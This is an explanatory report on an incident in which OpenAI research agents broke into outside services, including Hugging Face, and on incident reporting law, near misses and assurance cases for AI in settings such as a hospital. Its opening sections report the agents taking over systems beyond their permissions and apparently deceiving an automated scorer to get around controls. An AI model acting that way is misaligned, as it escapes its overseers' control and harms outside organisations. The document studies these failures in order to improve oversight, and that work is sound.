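OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, except where the report notes it, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. METR could not run the research model, and most transcripts were too long for people to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse them. METR caught several errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that the model had misled it. METR admits that its wish not to discourage companies from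 inviting outsiders influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

The arrangement was still much better than no outside review. On the first visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They pointed out the gaps, and by the third visit they had about 1,300, enough to revise several conclusions. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but a company under more legal pressure might have refused. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The terms of these investigations should be set before an incident, because afterwards the company has reasons to keep the scope narrow.

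### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that American state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as injury, death or enormous financial damage. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

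They considered every part of that definition uncertain, and the last part the hardest to satisfy. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's findings have since strengthened the case for deception, although the agents seem to have wanted to fool an automated scorer rather than people. Establishing this took weeks of investigation, which supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection. A law that requires a report only after deception is proved lets companies wait until they have finished investigating before they tell anyone about the incident.

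How European law applies is also open to dispute. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did disclose this incident to the AI Office. Sceptics can point out that the Act exempts research activities and that its definition of a serious incident covers particular kinds of harm, which do not include a break-in alone. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, fits the case better because it names serious cybersecurity breaches. If OpenAI learned of its models' role on 20 July, the code's five-day deadline was 25 July.

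OpenAI also reported a serious incident to the Commission after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) finds it hard to fit the event into the Act's definition, since nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. He notes that under the code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This makes it easier for a company to report a doubtful case, but the company still decides whether to report it.

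A better threshold would be something staff can observe immediately, such as a model accessing a system it had no permission to use. Nobody would need to prove deception or estimate catastrophic risk first.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. One example is the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service, which responders discovered on 5 July. A rule that depends on outside harm would not have covered the takeover, because it harmed nobody outside the company. Yet it was the best warning of what happened at Hugging Face a week later.

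Near misses are also more common than disasters, so counting them can reveal a change in a system's error rate sooner. Suppose the hospital tool misses 20 bleeds a year, radiologists find 19 of them in time, and one patient comes to harm. If the miss rate doubles, the hospital should expect 38 near misses and two harmed patients. The rise in near misses is almost certainly not chance, while the rise from one harmed patient to two easily could be.

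Hennis points out that the AI Act never mentions near misses, while the code of practice does in three places. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, must reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable, and may have to update their model report because of them. These requirements are useful, but they work only if staff record near misses and report them to someone with an overview of the whole organisation. At OpenAI, for example, one team had information in May that another team needed in July.

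A lower threshold could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, and companies might stop looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping the extra reports short, periodic and confidential, and allowing companies to combine and anonymise some of them, which seems a sensible compromise. The hospital tool's provider could log every near miss, send the regulator a quarterly count, and report immediately only when a patient is harmed or the count jumps. The regulator should occasionally audit the log, because a low count could mean that the provider is failing to record near misses.

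### Questions from Brussels

By 31 July, the European Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude models had broken into outside organisations during testing (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August. It first used that power later that month, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

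By October, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents. It had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission then asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Developers should answer the first three questions in their own incident reports, before a regulator asks.

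Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research.

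### What a closing report should contain

A closing report should let an outsider follow the incident from the first warning to the last repair. Its timeline should include what people knew and decided as well as what the system did. OpenAI's timeline gives many of the agents' actions to the minute, but leaves out why the on-call staff thought on 27 June that the test could continue. That decision probably mattered more than most of the technical steps.

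Investigators should look beyond the immediate cause of the harm. If the hospital tool misses a bleed because an update introduced a bug, they should also ask why the tests didn't find the bug, why the hospital installed the update without checking it, and why nobody noticed for a week. They should state how confident they are in each answer and which explanations they rejected.

The incident report should list everyone affected, what happened to their data or care, and when the company told them. OpenAI's technical report calls one affected service "Organization 1". A regulator should have the service's name, though there may be good reasons to withhold it from the public.

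Each fix needs an owner, a date and a status. OpenAI lists its measures under the heading "Changes made", but several entries describe tools it is still developing. A reviewer should separate finished work from plans, and ask about the plans again when they fall due.

The evidence most likely to be missing is proof that the fixes work. The hospital tool's provider should first reproduce the failure on the old version, because a test that the faulty version passes can't show that the new one is better. It should then run the same test and several variations on the repaired version, and repeat the whole exercise with the night staff. OpenAI could similarly have outsiders stage an unfamiliar escape attempt without warning the staff on call, then publish how long the staff took to stop it.

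## How the evidence is combined and independently reviewed

A hospital can have good test results, a red-team report, a monitoring plan and a rehearsed shutdown for an AI tool, and still not know whether to switch it on. Someone has to argue from this evidence to a decision, and an assurance case is that argument in writing.

The case starts with a top claim, such as "the tool is acceptably safe at this hospital". Its writers break this claim into narrower subclaims until evidence can support each one directly. At every step, they explain why the subclaims, if true, would make the claim above them true. They also list their assumptions and the known doubts, which specialists call defeaters. For example, one defeater for a claim about this hospital's detection rate is that the test scans came from a city with younger patients.

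### Notations and the AMLAS method

Most writers draw the argument as a diagram as well as describing it. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins trace the usual diagrams to the 1990s, when researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard built on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic. The claims, arguments and evidence (CAE) notation has one kind of node for each. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), rectangles hold claims, parallelograms hold the strategy for breaking a claim down, circles hold evidence and rounded rectangles hold context. *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services* uses these shapes to draw the safety argument for a hospital's emergency service.

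Writers of safety cases most easily leave out the argument that links the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published example for advanced AI that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Readers of such a diagram can't see what its writers assumed, for instance that the testers tried hard enough to make the model carry out an attack.

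York's AMLAS method has engineers build the safety case alongside the model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a GSN pattern that the engineers fill in with their own evidence. For a tool that reads medical images, they must define which types of imaging device it may use, because its performance may vary between them. They must also state what the data should contain. The guidance gives the example of a kidney-failure model trained on data from patients who were 93.6 per cent male, although doctors would use it for women too.

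For verification, people collect realistic cases that might break the model and hide them from its developers. Otherwise the developers could train the model to handle those cases without fixing the wider weakness.

A full AMLAS safety case takes a lot of work, even for one component. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* presents one for the pedestrian-detection component of an emergency braking system, and the method requires 34 separate pieces of evidence. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* applies AMLAS to a hospital tool for treating sepsis.

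AMLAS applies only to the learned component, so the hospital would still need a case covering the whole emergency department. AMLAS also assumes that someone has already worked out correctly what the component must do for the whole system. It focuses on models that developers train once on labelled examples, which suits the bleed detector but not a chatbot.

### A case for the hospital tool

Suppose the top claim is "Version 2.3 of the tool is acceptably safe for adult emergency patients at this hospital for the next 12 months". The hospital and the provider first have to agree on what "acceptably safe" means. They might decide that patients with bleeds must wait less on average than before, and that no scan may wait more than an hour for a reading.

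The argument then works through the ways in which the tool could hurt someone, from missed bleeds to a scrambled queue.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption or open doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The tool flags at least 90% of bleeds and at most 10% of healthy scans | Performance test: it flagged 282 of 300 bleeds (94%) and 9% of healthy scans | The test scans came from another city |
| It does so on both of the hospital's scanner models, and refuses scans from any other | Tests under changed conditions, with separate results for each scanner | The test included few patients with surgical clips |
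| No outsider can reorder the queue unnoticed | Red-team report and a check of the tool's permissions | The testers did not have the weights |
| Staff will notice if the tool starts to miss many more bleeds | Monitoring plan and a trial with secretly lowered scores | If the miss rate doubles here, the alarm has only a 24% chance of sounding in any month |
| Staff can switch the tool off and restore order of arrival within an hour | Response exercise: an unannounced shutdown at night | They have done it only once |
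| No scan waits more than an hour, whatever the tool does | Six months of queue records and the night rota | About five scans arrive each hour |

The last subclaim matters most. If it is true, a missed bleed delays the patient's care by at most an hour, so the case can still hold even if the claim about monitoring is rather weak. But the provider can't support this subclaim, because it depends on how many radiologists the hospital employs.

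### What a new scanner reopens

The hospital now buys a third scanner, a model whose images the tool has never processed. The hospital expects to take about 30 per cent of its head scans on the new machine.

The subclaim about scanners no longer holds as written, and the overall detection rate is in doubt because the mix of scans will change. The hospital also has to check the new machine's network connection for security weaknesses and monitor the machine separately. The results of the shutdown exercise mostly still apply, but staff should confirm that scans from the new machine also return to order of arrival after a shutdown.

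People are most likely to forget the subclaim about the waiting limit, because it has nothing to do with AI. Suppose the extra machine raises arrivals from five scans an hour to seven, and the radiologist still reads six. The backlog grows by one scan an hour, so after six hours a new arrival waits an hour. A busy evening could push waits past the limit even if the tool works perfectly on the new scans.

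On its own, the hospital would need more than three years to collect enough evidence from the new scanner. It sees 200 bleeds a year, of which about 60 will appear on that scanner, and it needs 200 to support a claim of 90 per cent detection if the tool catches 94 per cent of them. The provider could supply scans from other hospitals that use the same scanner model. Until there is enough evidence, the hospital can narrow the claim to exclude the new scanner, set the tool to reject its scans and leave them in the ordinary queue.

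AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an AI insurer's response to a Financial Stability Board consultation, favours this kind of targeted reassessment over starting again, as long as the organisation can show which parts the change does not affect. Its list of triggers for reassessment includes near misses and new model versions, data sources, permissions, suppliers and customer groups. An insurer has a commercial interest in frequent assessments, but the list is sensible, and a hospital could copy it into its case.

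### How to weigh a piece of evidence

A reviewer should first check that the evidence concerns the version and use under review, and then check how many cases the test included. A tool that really catches less than 90 per cent of bleeds would be unlikely to catch 94 per cent in a test of 300, as the provider's did.

She should also look at what the provider disclosed about failures. She needs the 18 missed scans themselves, not just the "94 per cent" figure, to see whether they were all thin bleeds.

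The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the test could have had a different result. Almost any tool would succeed in a demonstration on ten scans that the provider picked, so she learns almost nothing from a success.

Independence is the hardest quality to judge, because two reports can look separate when they aren't. Suppose the provider and a university each test the tool on the same 300 labelled bleeds, and both report that it detects 94 per cent. The radiologists who labelled the scans missed another 20 thin bleeds and marked those scans healthy, and the tool missed them too. Its real detection rate on these scans is 282 out of 320, or 88 per cent, which fails the 90 per cent criterion. The university could not discover this by repeating the test with the same labels.

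A second report on the same data adds little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a tool is good. A good tool passes a sound test 90 per cent of the time and a bad one passes 10 per cent of the time, but the dataset has a 20 per cent chance of containing a flaw that lets any tool pass. After one pass, the odds that the tool is good are about 3.3 to 1. A second pass on the same data raises them to only 4.1 to 1, while a pass on separate data, with its own 20 per cent chance of such a flaw, would raise them to 10.8 to 1. Repeating the test on the original data can never raise the odds above 5 to 1.

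So the reviewer should ask where the scans and the labels came from, not just who ran the test.

### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

Since 2024, researchers have tried to write safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies. Many of these cases rely on inability arguments, which use test results as evidence that a model can't do something dangerous, such as help with a serious cyberattack.

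Feakins and colleagues object that this work concentrates on the moment of release. In older industries, a safety case covers a system from the start of design to retirement. Engineers judge an aircraft's safety by the decisions they made throughout its development as well as its test results. By that standard, a developer should also have to explain what it left out of the training data and why, and what it will do after release.

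But developers of large models can't plan as aircraft engineers do. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that people discover what such a model can do only after training it. Suppliers may also update a model without telling the organisation that built a product on it, so the safety case may describe a version that is no longer in use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues propose a registry that would keep each validated version of a safety case so that oversight bodies could trace the changes.

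These points explain why the cases rely so heavily on late tests, but they don't justify leaving out other evidence. Even if a developer can't predict a model's abilities, it can still record why it chose its training data.

A further problem is that developers don't currently supply customers with safety cases for their models, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses the example of a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The company would need a safety case for the underlying model to build into its own. For the example, Barrett and colleagues could draw on one that Google DeepMind had published. The provider of the hospital agent would be in the same position as the robotics company, and could support claims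 about the agent's permissions much better than claims about the model inside it.

### Who reviews the case

| | Self-assessment | Internal audit | Third-party assurance | Notified body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything | Everything, in principle | Whatever the contract allows | The file, data and tests, and the model as a last resort |
| Skill | Knows the system best, but shares its builders' blind spots | Knows the company, but may need outside AI specialists | Can compare clients, but starts as a stranger to the system | Knows the product law, with varying AI skills |
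| Who pays | The provider | The provider, as employer | Usually the client under review | The provider, which also chooses the body |
| Power to refuse | Can hold back its own product | Can warn the board, but rarely stop a release | Can withhold a favourable report | Can withhold a certificate that the provider needs in order to sell |

The provider usually pays for each kind of review, so these reviewers differ less in who pays them than in whether they have the power to refuse. Unpaid reviewers can also face limits: METR's investigators at OpenAI took no money but worked within a scope agreed with the company. It helps if the buyer pays the assessor, but the provider still controls what the assessor sees.

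A buyer can also ask how many of the assessor's last 50 reviews ended in a refusal or a demand for changes. If none did, the assessor's approval is weak evidence, because the assessor might have approved a flawed system too.

### A trial of third-party assurance

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* describes one of the few attempts to build a review method and try it on real systems. The reviewer identifies everyone with a role in the system, from leaders to the people it affects, and interviews them about each stage of the system's life cycle. The reviewer also collects data, code and test results, then grades both the process and the outcome at each stage, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The whole system gets one of four overall grades, the lowest of which means that the reviewer had too little access to judge.

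The research team tried the method on two systems:

- At a large private firm, it interviewed four people about a tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already withdrawn. The firm had built the tool partly because leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, and had not properly consulted the people meant to use it. One designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for".
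- At a public agency, it interviewed seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. One user wanted to know what effect the tool had on people who needed housing, but had no way to find out.

Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance also commented on the method. They mostly found it complete and easy to learn, though one thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Another could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to it. Unless a law or a customer requires the method, this unwillingness may well be the biggest obstacle to its use.

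The findings are useful, but they don't show that the method makes AI systems safer. The team used its interviews about the tagging tool to design the grading scheme and then applied the scheme to the same tool, so this was not a fully independent test. It collected no data, models or performance results in either trial, so a strict reviewer might have had to give both systems the lowest grade. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the research centre that helped to fund the work. The team acknowledges that a better test would follow several systems for years and compare them with similar systems that had no such review.

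### A proposal for internal audit

Internal auditors are at a company all year, while outside reviewers see it for only a few days or weeks. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose that leading AI companies set up internal audit teams that report directly to the board, as banks and listed companies already do. They found little evidence that outside reviews of these companies go beyond particular models and security certificates to examine how each company controls its risks overall.

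Auditors would work at three levels. For the model, they would check whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what it really does. For the surrounding systems, they would check access controls, monitoring and incident response. For governance, they would check who can stop a release and whether warnings reach that person. Findings about models go out of date fastest and cost the most to produce, while findings about governance last longest.

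Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a company with annual audits would release about three between audits. They suggest auditing different subjects at different frequencies and having a chief auditor inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. Sensitive material could stay in a secure room, or auditors could see it only for a limited time.

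The EU's code of practice lends some support to the idea of an internal auditor, because signatories must make someone responsible for providing assurance about their risk management and report the results to the board or its equivalent. But nobody has tried the proposal, and an auditor whose salary depends on a company in a hurry may hesitate to tell a powerful founder to wait. It would help if only the board could dismiss the auditor, and if the auditor's unresolved objections went to the regulator.

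### The Nimrod safety case

The main criticism of assurance cases is that they become advocacy for a decision someone has already made. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* compares an assurance case to a legal case presented in court. The comparison also illustrates the criticism, because a lawyer presents only one side.

The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had been declared safe in its safety case, but leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe, a danger that went back to design choices made decades before.

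*The Nimrod Review* (2009) examined how this happened. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extract from the review calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with a Ministry of Defence team. Another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser, but its involvement was evidently not enough to make the safety case sound.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, said in a speech that the safety case had cost several hundred thousand pounds, but 40 per cent of the risks remained open or poorly controlled, including the one that killed the crew (Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). He added that the engineers and crews at the aircraft's home base had no part in the case, that few knew it existed, and that officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

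He found the same habits in military safety cases generally. Their writers argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, and auditors checked whether people had followed the procedure rather than whether the conclusions were right. The Nimrod fleet had already been flying for decades when its safety case was written, so probably no one expected the case to ground it. A hospital that buys a tool before commissioning its safety case creates the same temptation to argue that the tool is safe instead of looking for its dangers.

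### Three replies to the criticism

Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them, but he wanted them to be shorter and written with the people who operate the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected risk cases. Other defenders of safety cases have suggested changes to how people write and review them.

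The best-known approach is to record the counter-arguments. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) would require developers to search for defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might be wrong, and to document that search. It also describes a counter-case, which argues for the opposite of the top claim. For the hospital tool, a night radiologist could write the case that the tool is not acceptably safe, and the provider would have to answer each point.

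A provider can make the search for defeaters look thorough by filling the record with weak doubts and answering them all. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that established methods of analysing failures have guidelines for when to stop, but the search for defeaters doesn't. Practitioners also disagree about whether to keep a doubt in the case once they have answered it. They should keep it, because the new scanner may make it valid again.

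Independent challenge is the obvious remedy for weak doubts, provided it comes early. *Assurance 2.0* observes that outside reviewers usually arrive towards the end, when changes are expensive. Only about a quarter of interviewees in the practitioner study described a review that checks, step by step, whether the lower claims support the higher one. Others described working through checklists, which can confirm that a section exists without showing that its argument is sound.

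Barrett and colleagues also propose testing the person who signs off on the case, because they worry that people in a hurry will approve cases that AI has written and nobody has understood. The decision-maker would have to explain the argument, reason with it, predict what follows from it, challenge it and revise it, and list what they still don't understand. The head of radiology, for example, might have to say without notes what the tool will do with a scan from the new machine. Barrett and colleagues have designed such tests but haven't yet given them to anyone. Even so, a few unscripted questions would have improved the radiology sign-off with little effort.

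Finally, a case can have an expiry date. The hospital's case might lapse after 12 months, or as soon as someone connects a new scanner. This works only if the tool is switched off when the case lapses, even if the renewal is unfinished. The threat of switching off a useful tool puts pressure on reviewers to renew, so the hospital should start the review a few months before the case expires.

### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

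Nobody knows whether safety cases work. Habli and colleagues call the evidence for their value "poor". They found that the main study of the question relied on published literature and practitioners' accounts of their own practice. Reports of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. The admission is credible because Habli and Hawkins both helped to write AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine learning.

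*Ethical Assurance* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion and explains why data are scarce. Regulators mostly require safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where accidents are terrible but rare, so there are few accidents to count. It is also hard to separate the effect of a safety case from the effect of the careful culture around it. Nimrod doesn't settle whether safety cases work, because one bad safety case can't show how many accidents good ones prevented.

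There is little evidence that safety cases work, but Habli and colleagues point out that few other safety activities have better support. A safety case also costs money, so it is useful to compare it with what else that money could buy. For the hospital, a second radiologist at night might prevent more harm than a safety case.

Researchers could fairly easily test a narrower question, whether an assurance case helps reviewers find flaws in the evidence. They could plant ten flaws in the evidence for one AI system, such as two tests that rely on the same dataset and a result from the wrong version of the system. One group of reviewers would receive this evidence as an assurance case and another would receive it as a set of ordinary reports. If the group with the assurance case found no more of the flaws, it would be hard to argue that preparing the case was worth the effort.
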